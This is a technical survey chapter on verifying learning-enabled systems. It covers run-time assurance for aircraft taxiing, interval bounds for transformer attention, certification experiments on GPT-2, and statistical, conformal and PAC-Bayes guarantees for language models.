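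### Switching to a trusted controller

After an alarm, the vehicle needs a safe fallback, usually provided by a design called run-time assurance. The learned component controls the vehicle while the monitors detect no problem. Otherwise, the system switches to a simpler controller that engineers can verify by ordinary means.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how Collins Aerospace applied this to taxiing. One monitor estimates the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, another detects the centre line with conventional image processing, and a third uses inertial sensors. A separate monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data. Software selects the most trustworthy position estimate and issues one of three commands:

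- NORMAL leaves the network in control.
- SLOW reduces the speed, which shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover.
- HALT stops the aircraft.

To test the design, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it in a simulated afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the position estimate and issues the commands, along with a proof that the software is correct. The proof covers this software, and the demonstration covers a few examples of a faulty network. Neither shows that the position estimates are accurate enough.

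Cofer raises the more basic question of whether engineers can always build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They could in the taxiing demonstration, largely because satellite navigation already gave a good estimate of the aircraft's position. But if that estimate is always available, the aircraft hardly needs a network to find the centre line. The network is most useful when satellite navigation fails, but the monitors then have to rely on less accurate estimates.

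Adding a detector and fallback controller reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 cycles per second in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. Stopping is a poor fallback in the air, so the simulated drone in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* plans a landing it can always break off to fly into open space. In Assured Autonomy's second phase, Collins moved on to collision avoidance, with a conventional avoidance program as the fallback. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a later flight test by Cofer and others of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

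### Assurance cases

An assurance case starts from a main claim, such as "the network will not cause the aircraft to leave the taxiway", and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence to support it. In the Collins assurance case for taxiing, the smaller claims concern the switching design, the variety of monitors, the correctness of the switching software and the suitability of the fallback actions. The team built the case with Resolute, a tool that ties the argument to a model of the system's architecture.

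For the underwater vehicle, engineers divided a whole mission, following a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles, into smaller claims, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026). They used Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw such arguments, and bowtie diagrams, which put a hazard in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an assurance case for one such vehicle, BlueROV2, meant to show that engineers have reduced each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The paper uses this case to test language models at writing assurance cases.

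An argument like this can be complete without showing how likely an accident is. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) tries to quantify the claims. It treats taxiing as a reliability problem and counts any deviation of 2 metres or more from the centre line as a failure. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) suggest that such numbers could help regulators before approval and could be used during operation to determine when to switch to a fallback. For this to work, the evidence has to concern the same requirement. The limit was 1.5 metres in Boeing's tests, 2 metres in the 2020 paper and 10 metres in the proof by Katz, Corso and colleagues, so none of these results can simply replace another.

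### What aviation certification requires

Civil aviation software has to follow the DO-178C standard, which requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers write tests for each requirement, then check which parts of the code the tests ran, because code that no test has reached may do something nobody intended.

Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because the code is mostly multiplications and additions, and almost any test runs all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody can trace to a requirement. Cofer concluded in 2020 that neither code coverage nor formal methods could yet rule out unintended behaviour in a learned component. Verifiers have improved greatly since then, but closed-loop proofs for camera-based systems still deal with small images from a generator.

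With run-time assurance, the network may still behave unexpectedly, but monitors and a fallback are supposed to prevent it from endangering the aircraft. The Collins demonstration followed ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term. It cites Auto GCAS, which takes over from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. Auto GCAS contains no neural network, so it supports the case for monitors and fallbacks but provides no evidence about learned components.

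Assured Autonomy's main contribution to certification was therefore a worked example of this design, with an accompanying assurance case. Cofer described the goal as persuading the US Federal Aviation Administration that such monitors are sufficient. Manufacturers could then update a network without having the whole aircraft certified again. This was an aim for the standard, and the regulator had not accepted it. Researchers are still proposing other routes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), for example, presents safety nets as a way to certify neural networks by design.

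According to Collins Aerospace, civil certification assumes that developers have completely specified and verified a component's behaviour before it enters service. Developers can't do this for a network that works from camera images because of the specification gap. Military buyers face the same obstacle, because their procurement rules refer to the civil process.

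## Transformers and language models

Akinwande and colleagues made their perception network easier to verify by replacing its attention layers, which contain calculations that are hard to bound, with convolutional ones. Language model developers can't easily make that swap because current language models are transformers, a kind of network built around attention.

### What attention does to bounds

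A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its smallest version uses 768 numbers for each. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes three shorter lists of 64 numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, sets out the calculation for one query and n tokens, which for GPT-2 comes to:

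- Score of token j: sⱼ = (q · kⱼ)/√64
- Weight of token j: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))
- Output: a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is then a weighted average of the values.

A layer in an ordinary ReLU network multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so the head multiplies one uncertain number by another. It does so again when it multiplies the attention weights by the values.

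Interval bounds can be loose when two multiplied quantities depend on the same input. For example, let q = 1 + x and k = 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Both lie between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 on their product. The true product is 1 − x², which never exceeds 1.

Straight-line bounds help less than one might hope. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe two planes that lie above any such product. In the example, they are qk ≤ 2q and qk ≤ 2k. Either one alone still allows 4, and the established method always uses the same one. Liu and colleagues take the smaller of the two, which they can write as 2q − ReLU(2q − 2k). Replacing this ReLU with a line of adjustable slope α, as α-CROWN does for ordinary neurons, gives

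qk ≤ 2(1 − α)q + 2αk.

With α = ½, the right-hand side is q + k, which always equals 2 here, half the interval bound but still twice the true maximum.

These errors add up. A score in GPT-2 is the sum of 64 products, divided by 8. If the bound on each product is too high by 1, the bound on the score is too high by at least 8. Softmax then takes the exponential of the score, so the bound on the result is too high by a factor of at least e⁸, or about 3,000.

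Intervals also leave out the constraint that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. From the intervals alone, the second token could tie with the first at 0.5. But the three lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token has the largest weight.

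Layer normalisation, which transformers apply repeatedly, causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. If a verifier knows only that the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 2, a number fixed at 1 can become anything between 0.5 and 10. Zhang and colleagues tighten the bounds using the fact that none of d normalised numbers can exceed √(d − 1), which is about 27.7 for GPT-2. On a small two-layer transformer, this limit and the rule that weights add up to 1 reduced the average width of the output bounds from 4,481 to 7.6.

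Ataei proves that the product of query and key makes an attention head hard to verify, rather than softmax, which is usually considered the main obstacle. An algorithm can find a head's exact worst case in polynomial time if the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes, but the problem becomes NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query varies too. Ataei's method bounds the whole head at once, because separate bounds for each operation add up worst cases that can't all happen together. On all 144 heads of GPT-2, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The tests treated each head separately and varied its numerical inputs, so they don't show how errors build up through the model's 12 layers.

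### Memory and the number of prompts

Tighter bounds would still have to be stored, and the bounds for a transformer can take up far more memory than its weights. Dividing the weights between GPUs, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin did, doesn't solve this problem. A prompt of eight tokens gives GPT-2 8 × 768 = 6,144 input numbers. Each layer also outputs 6,144 numbers, and a linear upper bound on each output needs a coefficient for every input. This makes about 38 million coefficients, or 150 megabytes at four bytes each. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the same bounds would take up 2.4 terabytes.

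A verifier can represent products exactly by keeping them as polynomials, but the number of terms grows quickly. Multiplying two expressions of 100 terms each can give 10,000 terms, and multiplying two of the results can give 100 million. In practice, the verifier has to merge or drop terms to save memory, then loosen its bounds to account for the error.

Both difficulties arise even for a small region around one prompt. Covering every prompt is a separate problem, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ prompts of length n. GPT-2 has about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token prompts, which would take four years to check at a million per second. Four-token prompts would take about 200,000 years at the same rate.

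Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a sound verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of prompts. Even if the verifier has tested every prompt but one and found only good answers, it can't yet report a proof, because a model that misbehaves only on the last prompt would have given the same answers. The verifier may find a counterexample much sooner, and a statistical guarantee needs far fewer queries.

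A verifier with access to the weights is not subject to this lower bound, since it can check many prompts at once. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) verified text classifiers for sentences in which each word can be replaced by any of its synonyms. A sentence of ten words with five choices for each has almost 10 million versions. On long sentences, checking the versions one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as their method. Verification of this kind requires a set of allowed texts with a structure that the verifier can use, and the set of everything a user might type has very little such structure.

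### From small classifiers to GPT-2

Most work on verifying transformers concerns classifiers. Researchers usually report how much tighter their bounds are than those of an earlier method. Bonaert and colleagues certified regions with an average radius 28 times larger than the previous best. *GaLileo*, a 2024 method with new linear bounds for softmax, certified radii up to 3.24 times larger than those certified by an older version of CROWN for transformers. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of adjustable bounds for the products in attention. Liu and colleagues tested their combined planes on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, the most complex based on TinyBERT, a compressed language model. On most of the 1,400 tasks, their bounds were more precise than those of a standard method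 from 2020 but took longer to compute.

Zhang and colleagues went further and applied their method to the whole of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They also tested BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters. The table compares their results with those for the vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026, which have about 70,000 parameters:

| Model | What must stay the same | Largest change to each input number | Certified | No failure found by attacks |
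|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Image label | 1/255 | 123 of 200 | 200 |
| BERT-tiny | Positive or negative verdict | 0.002 | 95 of 100 | 98 |
| GPT-2 | Most likely next token | 0.0005 | 49 of 50 | 50 |
| GPT-2 | Most likely next token | 0.001 | 46 of 50 | 48 |
| GPT-2 | Most likely next token | 0.002 | 20 of 50 | 45 |

The rows differ in difficulty. The vision figure, from Ladner and colleagues, is α,β-CROWN's result on a benchmark that excludes easy images and images that were successfully attacked. GPT-2 took about 22 seconds per prompt.

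For the two language models, the changes apply to the numbers the model uses to represent tokens. By the researchers' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region around a prompt contains no other text. A certificate shows that the prediction stays the same under these small changes, but it doesn't cover even one typing error or synonym.

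A larger region would often contain real failures. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, and GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. For those sentences, the specification "the next token stays the same" is false, so a better verifier would only find the counterexample sooner.

### Whether the GPT-2 result is a proof

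Zhang and colleagues avoid carrying bounds through all 12 layers. They treat the whole network as an almost straight function near the original prompt x₀. For a small change δ in the input,

f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + r,

where J contains the slope of each output with respect to each input number, and r is the error of the straight-line approximation. The shortcut makes a large difference. When the team carried its bounds through GPT-2's layers one at a time, it could certify none of the attention patterns it tested in the second layer. With the straight-line method, it certified 48%.

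The first two terms of the formula are easy to bound, so the certificate depends on an upper limit for r. Computing a tight limit is intractable for a network of this size, so the team estimates one from samples. It measures how much the slopes vary at 30 points near the prompt and multiplies the largest value by a safety factor.

GPT-2 has too many possible next tokens for the team to compute slopes for all of them, so the team uses slopes only to check that the leading token stays ahead of the next 19 candidates. For the other 50,237 tokens, it uses a cruder limit. It measures how far the network's final hidden values move at 20 nearby points, doubles the largest movement, and calculates how much any token's score could then rise. At a change of 0.002, this second check fails for 25 of the 45 prompts that pass the first.

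With an earlier safety factor of 1.5 for GPT-2, the method certified two cases in which an attack then changed the next token. The team raised the factor to 2.0, which eliminated both false certificates and reduced the share of prompts certified at 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

The result is therefore an empirical estimate, not a proof. A proof needs a limit that holds at every point in the region, and the largest of 20 samples may be below the true maximum. Doubling it gives a valid limit only if the largest sample is at least half the true maximum, which nobody has shown.

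Random sampling can greatly underestimate the largest possible change in a function's output. Suppose a function adds up 6,144 inputs, each of which can move up or down by ε. The largest possible change is 6,144ε. If every input moves at random, the change is typically about 78ε, and the largest of 20 attempts is usually below 200ε. Doubling that result still gives less than a tenth of the true maximum. The gap may be much smaller for GPT-2, but sampling alone cannot establish that.

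Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe all their certified results as sound, and they offer two kinds of support. The first is that attacks found no false certificate among 450 combinations of input and radius for the two models. This is useful evidence because the attacks follow the network's gradients, which makes them much better at searching than random sampling. But it is weaker than it seems, because the team had chosen the factor of 2.0 to remove the known failures.

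The other argument is that the sampled value of r lies well below a provable limit. On a four-layer toy transformer, the limit was between 75 and 2,000 times the sampled value. The team takes this as a sign that sampling is safe, but the true maximum could still be above the sampled value, anywhere up to the provable limit. A certificate based on the provable limit would be sound, but it would probably fail for almost every prompt.

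The estimate is not a statistical guarantee either, because it has no stated confidence level. The BERT-tiny results, which use a safety factor of 1.5, have the same weakness. For comparison, the team also ran α-CROWN, whose bounds do not depend on sampling, on a modified BERT-tiny. The verifier did not support one of the network's functions, and replacing that function lowered the model's accuracy on the test sentences from 100% to 90%. α-CROWN certified nine of ten sentences at the two smaller radii and eight at 0.002. Rounding aside, this small experiment is better evidence of a proof than the more impressive GPT-2 figures.

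The paper's only GPT-2 results that need no sampling concern the first layer. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads there that seem to detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same when every input number can change by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. A researcher who looked only at the original sentences would have classified both heads the same way.

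### Single layers of larger models

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. They instead verify single layers of GPT-2 and of Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

Their specification comes from interpretability research. The neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a replacement network for part of a layer, with only a few neurons active at a time, and give each neuron a label such as "pathogen". A safety auditor could read the labels to decide whether a request is dangerous, but only if the replacement still matches the original after someone rewords the request. In symbols, the requirement is

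for all h in H, every number in replacement(h) is within δ of the corresponding number in original(h),

where H is a set of values that could enter the layer.

For one kind of replacement in an early layer of GPT-2, a verifier proved an error bound δ below 1. This bound isn't very informative, because rewording a sentence can change the model's values by about as much. The bounds get worse in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so the bounds are worse partly because the replacements are less accurate, and not only because of the verifier's limits.

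Retraining one replacement with verification in mind reduced its proven δ by about 90%. Even then, the proof guaranteed a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active labels. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, whose behaviour changes when the wording does.

The set H also limits what these proofs cover. Ladner and Althoff build it by running examples of reworded sentences through the model. They do not carry a set of inputs through all the earlier layers, because the bounds would become too loose. Other inputs could therefore produce values outside H. To fix this, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block of the network separately and showing that its outputs lie within the next block's input set. If this held for every block, the proofs together would cover the whole model, but it does not yet hold. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, for example,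 the input set is about five times too small.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a larger version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters. In 41% of cases, they certified that the most-attended token in the second layer stays the same, while attacks failed to change it in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes, and the results again rely on a sampled error term.

### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

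All these methods work through the network's calculations without using any understanding of how it solves its task. Researchers who have that understanding may be able to write a much shorter proof of the network's accuracy, called a compact proof. Gross, Agrawal and others did this in 2024 for a small transformer that returns the largest of several numbers.

An invented example shows how such a proof can work. Suppose a transformer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should return the largest. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. With ten numbers there would be 10¹⁸, which is too many. But suppose that researchers have found a single attention head that attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. They can then prove the model's accuracy in three steps:

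1. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, the head can produce only 64 × 64 = 4,096 different scores. A program computes them all and finds, say, that a larger number always scores at least 5 more than a smaller one.
2. The largest of four numbers therefore receives at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵), or 98%, of the attention.
3. For each of the 64 numbers, the program checks that copying it with 98% of the attention gives the right answer, whatever the remaining 2% contributes.

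This takes thousands of calculations instead of millions, and the number of scores stays the same when the input gets longer. If the researchers are wrong about how the head works, one of the checks on the actual weights fails, so their mistake cannot produce a false proof.

The resulting bound is weaker because the first step keeps only the smallest gap between scores and the third assumes the worst possible contribution from the other numbers, although the two may never occur together. If the head separates 40 from 41 by only 0.5, for example, the proof may have to leave out inputs that contain both, even if the model gets them right. A proof that covers 80% of all inputs shows that accuracy is at least 80%, while the true figure might be 99%. Checking more cases can recover some of the difference, but it makes the proof longer.

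Unlike a local robustness result, a result of this kind applies to the whole input space, but it needs a task with an exact right answer and a mechanism that somebody has worked out. Zhang and colleagues describe the facts used in the 2024 proof as hand-crafted. Nobody has a comparable account of how a large language model answers ordinary questions.

### Translation into automata

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler kind of machine with a finite number of states. Each token the automaton reads moves it between states with certain weights. It assigns a number to any text, such as the text's probability, by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results. Computer scientists already have algorithms for checking properties of these automata and for deciding whether two are equivalent.

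The translation starts by turning attention into a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) had used such an equivalence to certify robustness. For a given query, the summary needs only the running total of the exponentiated scores and the weighted average of the values so far. If two tokens both have a score of 0 and their values are 1 and 3, the second token raises both the total and the average from 1 to 2, and the average is the correct output. The formula that Agarwal and colleagues print would give 1 because it divides this average by the total again, and removing the extra division corrects it.

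The next step is to build a large table in which each row is a possible beginning of a text, each column is a possible ending, and each entry is the model's output for the two joined together. If the table has a simple enough structure, a standard matrix calculation extracts an automaton from it.

The table raises the problem of counting prompts again. With a two-letter alphabet and beginnings and endings of up to five letters, it has 63 rows and 63 columns. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it has 2.5 billion entries if the beginnings and endings are at most one token long, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ if they are at most two. The method also needs another table of the same size for every token in the vocabulary.

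The translation loses accuracy because the table stops at a chosen length and the matrix calculation keeps only a chosen number of states. The construction also covers only single-layer transformers, while GPT-2 has 12 layers.

Agarwal and colleagues add a test that uses samples of a model's output to judge whether its distribution is close to an automaton's, measured by the sum of all the differences in probability. Even if that sum is at most 0.01, the probability of any particular kind of text can differ by 0.005. If the automaton never produces a forbidden text, a model this close to it could still do so in one answer out of 200.

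### From one token to a long answer

GPT-2 is small by current standards. The model card for *LOMONOSOV ZENIT 27B 1M INDEV*, an adaptation of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B, lists 26.9 billion parameters, about 217 times as many as GPT-2, 6,100 times as many as BERT-tiny and 380,000 times as many as the vision transformers in VNN-COMP. The card also lists a context window extended to a million tokens, whereas the GPT-2 experiments used prompts of eight tokens.

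Even a sound proof about the next token of a much larger model would guarantee little about a long answer. A language model adds each token it produces to the prompt and then predicts the next one. To prove that a 20-token answer stays the same, a verifier needs 20 proofs, each with a longer prompt than the last. If each proof succeeded 92% of the time, as in the middle row for GPT-2, and the outcomes were independent, all 20 would succeed for only 19% of prompts. Many systems also choose each token at random according to its probability, so a proof that one token remains the most likely doesn't limit how often the system picks another.

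A stable token also does not show that the answer is correct or harmless, since a refusal and a set of dangerous instructions can both begin with "I". The specification would have to cover the meaning of the whole answer, so the specification gap applies here too.

Agents, which are language models that use software tools, are harder still to verify. An agent might open a web page or run a program, and each result becomes part of the prompt from which it chooses its next action. A proof about the taxiing aircraft could go from one step to the next because two equations limited where the aircraft would be. No equations limit what a web page may contain, so after the agent's first action the verifier no longer has a small set of inputs to start from.

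## Statistical guarantees for language models

An evaluator can bound a language model's failure rate without looking inside the model. The evaluator draws prompts at random from some source, runs the model on each and counts the bad answers. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the method works as well for the largest models as for GPT-2.

### Counting failures

The bound of roughly 3/n after a clean run of n trials follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of prompts. The probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be very lucky, so the evaluator rules out every p that would give a clean run a probability below 5%. The largest p that remains solves

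(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the solution is about ln(20)/n, or 3/n. With 95% confidence, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%. A bound of one in a billion needs about three billion such trials, which would take almost a year at 100 trials per second. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials, since going from 95% to 99.9% only raises the bound from 3/n to 6.9/n.

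The same reasoning works when k trials fail. The evaluator rules out every p for which k or fewer failures would have a probability below 5%, so the upper bound solves

P(at most k failures in n trials) = 0.05.

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. For 3,000 trials it gives:

| Failures | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
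| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

Error rates estimated from small samples have wide margins of uncertainty. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tests rules for when the small model Gemma 2 2B should decline to answer, and allows one kind of error at a rate of up to 50%. A rule with 6 errors in 22 cases passed because the upper bound on its error rate was 47%. Another rule, with 8 errors, had an observed rate of only 36% but failed because its upper bound was 56%.

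A sample with no harmful outputs also leaves open whether the model ever produces one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes both lower and upper bounds on the probability of a harmful output, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero whenever the sample contains none.

An evaluator who tries many versions of a system and keeps the best one has to correct for luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for prompts that tell a language model to act as a guardrail, a filter that blocks malicious requests. It puts an upper bound on the share of attacks the guardrail misses, and when there are N candidate prompts, it divides the permitted chance of a wrong bound by N. If that chance is 5%, N is 100, and the guardrail catches all n malicious requests in a test, the bound rises from 3/n to 7.6/n. Certifying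 a miss rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 7,600 test requests instead of 3,000.

The chance of error also grows when an evaluator issues many certificates. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a detector still recognises a harmful prompt after an attacker changes some words or adds a suffix. It uses a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full experiments took about two weeks on eight GPUs. Each certificate has 99% confidence, but if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong could be as high as 40%.

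### Certifying a distribution of prompts

For a language model, an engineer can define the source of the trials as a program that generates prompts. For example, a program could combine one of 500 symptoms, one of 40 ways of asking for advice and one of 10 languages, which makes 200,000 possible prompts. Suppose 3,000 of these (1.5%), drawn at random, produce no dangerous answer. Then, with 95% confidence, at most about 200 of the 200,000 prompts produce one, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This bound doesn't cover symptoms that aren't on the list.

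*Lumos* (2025) certifies systems built on language models by sampling from a specification of this kind. It includes a template that a language model uses to turn a plain-English specification into a Python program that draws the samples, runs the system and prints a Clopper–Pearson interval. This saves work, but a mistake in the generated program changes the distribution that the guarantee covers, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the interval.

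The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 questions with 100 trivial rewordings each, the model may succeed or fail on all the rewordings of a question together. The evidence is then closer to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.

Someone also has to decide which answers are bad. For thousands of answers, this is usually another language model, called a judge. An answer can be harmful only if the judge flags it or the judge is wrong about it, so

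true failure rate ≤ rate of flagged answers + judge's error rate.

The second term can be much larger than the first. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) computed guaranteed limits on the error rates of five judges. On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled prompts and answers, their best method gave limits between 16.9% and 22.6%. If the best of these judges flags none of 3,000 answers from the same source, the rate of flagged answers is below 0.1%, but the guaranteed limit on harmful answers is about 17%, because every error the limit allows could be a harmful answer that the judge missed. Checking the 3,000 answers by hand would remove most of this gap, but hand-checking would be impractical for the millions of trials needed to establish a much smaller failure rate.

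### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vanderbilt University's monitors used to detect unusual images, can also produce sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate. For multiple-choice questions it works as follows:

1. The evaluator collects n questions with known answers that the model has not trained on.
2. Each true answer gets a score for how badly it fits the model's prediction, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
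3. The evaluator sorts the scores and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the acceptable error rate.
4. For a new question, the system returns every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 999 questions and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It falls in the first 900 with a probability of 90%, and in those cases the set contains the true answer. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general guarantee:

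1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower limit assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the questions, including the new one, carries no information. It holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets, and a set that lists all four options is useless because it contains the correct answer without ruling anything out.

Free text has no list of options, so conformal factuality, a 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto, splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a risk score and deletes those at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, the evaluator could take 99 answers that people have checked and note the lowest risk score among the false claims in each. With an α of 10%, the threshold is the tenth smallest of these scores. After the deletions, at least 90% of new answers contain no false claims, but this includes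 answers from which the system has deleted every claim.

The guarantee is an average over questions, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If 80% of questions are easy and their sets contain the truth 99% of the time, overall coverage is still 90% when the sets for the hard questions contain it only 54% of the time. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) addresses this by letting the threshold depend on features of the prompt. In its tests on reasoning and question-answering benchmarks, coverage came close to the target in every difficulty group, and the sets were smaller than those of the ordinary method. The method helps only with kinds of difficulty that the chosen features reflect.

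A system can also use a calibrated threshold to decide when to pass a question to a person. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) has models state their confidence and lets them answer only above a threshold. The threshold is certified only if a Clopper–Pearson bound puts the error rate among those answers at 20% or less. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-14B cleared the threshold on 99.8% of questions and got 8.1% of those wrong. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it cleared the threshold on only 43.6%. Most combinations of model and dataset received no certified threshold. With a limit of 10%, none did, not even Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, because the samples were too small to prove an error rate that low.

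### Generalisation bounds

The methods above need examples that played no part in training. A generalisation bound instead uses a model's error on the training data to set an upper limit on its error on new data. Because training error usually underestimates error on new data, the bound adds a penalty for how much the model could have memorised.

For a single model chosen in advance, m random examples would give a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2m), where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong bound. But training selects one model out of a vast number, so the bound needs the same kind of correction as the choice among guardrail prompts. If C bits are enough to describe what training changed, there are at most 2ᶜ candidates of that length, and

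true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2m).

Researchers derive bounds like this using a framework called PAC-Bayes. A change that takes 6,000 bits to describe, learned from 456,285 examples, adds about 7 percentage points to the bound, while a million-bit change would add about 87. Bounds that exceed 100% error are called vacuous, and they are hard to avoid for language models because the models have so many parameters, according to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025).

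Researchers therefore restrict what training can change. Lamb and colleagues adjust existing safety judges with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. On BeaverTails, even these additions took up between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, and every bound was vacuous. A far more restricted version shares its few adjustable numbers among the weight matrices of each layer and rounds them coarsely. At its smallest, it changes a judge with 8 billion parameters using only 80 bits. This version gave the limits of 16.9% to 22.6%. Its error rate on the test examples was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than that of ordinary LoRA.

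With 300,000 examples and so few bits, the penalty is very small, so most of the 16.9% is the judge's actual error rate. Better mathematics would lower the 16.9% only slightly, so a large reduction requires a better judge.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, after training it by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. A language model makes random choices as it writes, so they drew the random numbers separately and treated them as part of the input, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt and those numbers. They trained one copy of the model freely, taught a heavily restricted copy to imitate it, and rounded the restricted copy's changes to five possible values. The rounded copy kept 84% to 97% of the first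 copy's performance.

The tests covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 438,908 to 2.5 million problems in each area. In every area, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the trained model's measured accuracy. This shows that training taught the model something that carries over to new problems of the same kind.

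It is a less efficient way to certify the model than an ordinary test, though. If the team had held back 4,096 mathematics problems, less than 1% of the total, the guaranteed accuracy would have been within 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy at the same 95% confidence, and the model would not have needed compressing. Generalisation bounds are more practical when labelled examples are scarce. Lamb and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds on one dataset of only 792 examples, where holding back a useful test set would leave much less data for training.

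Both studies assume that the starting model was fixed without reference to the examples used for the bound. Their datasets are largely public, and the bound would be invalid if the starting model's developers had already trained it on some of the same examples.

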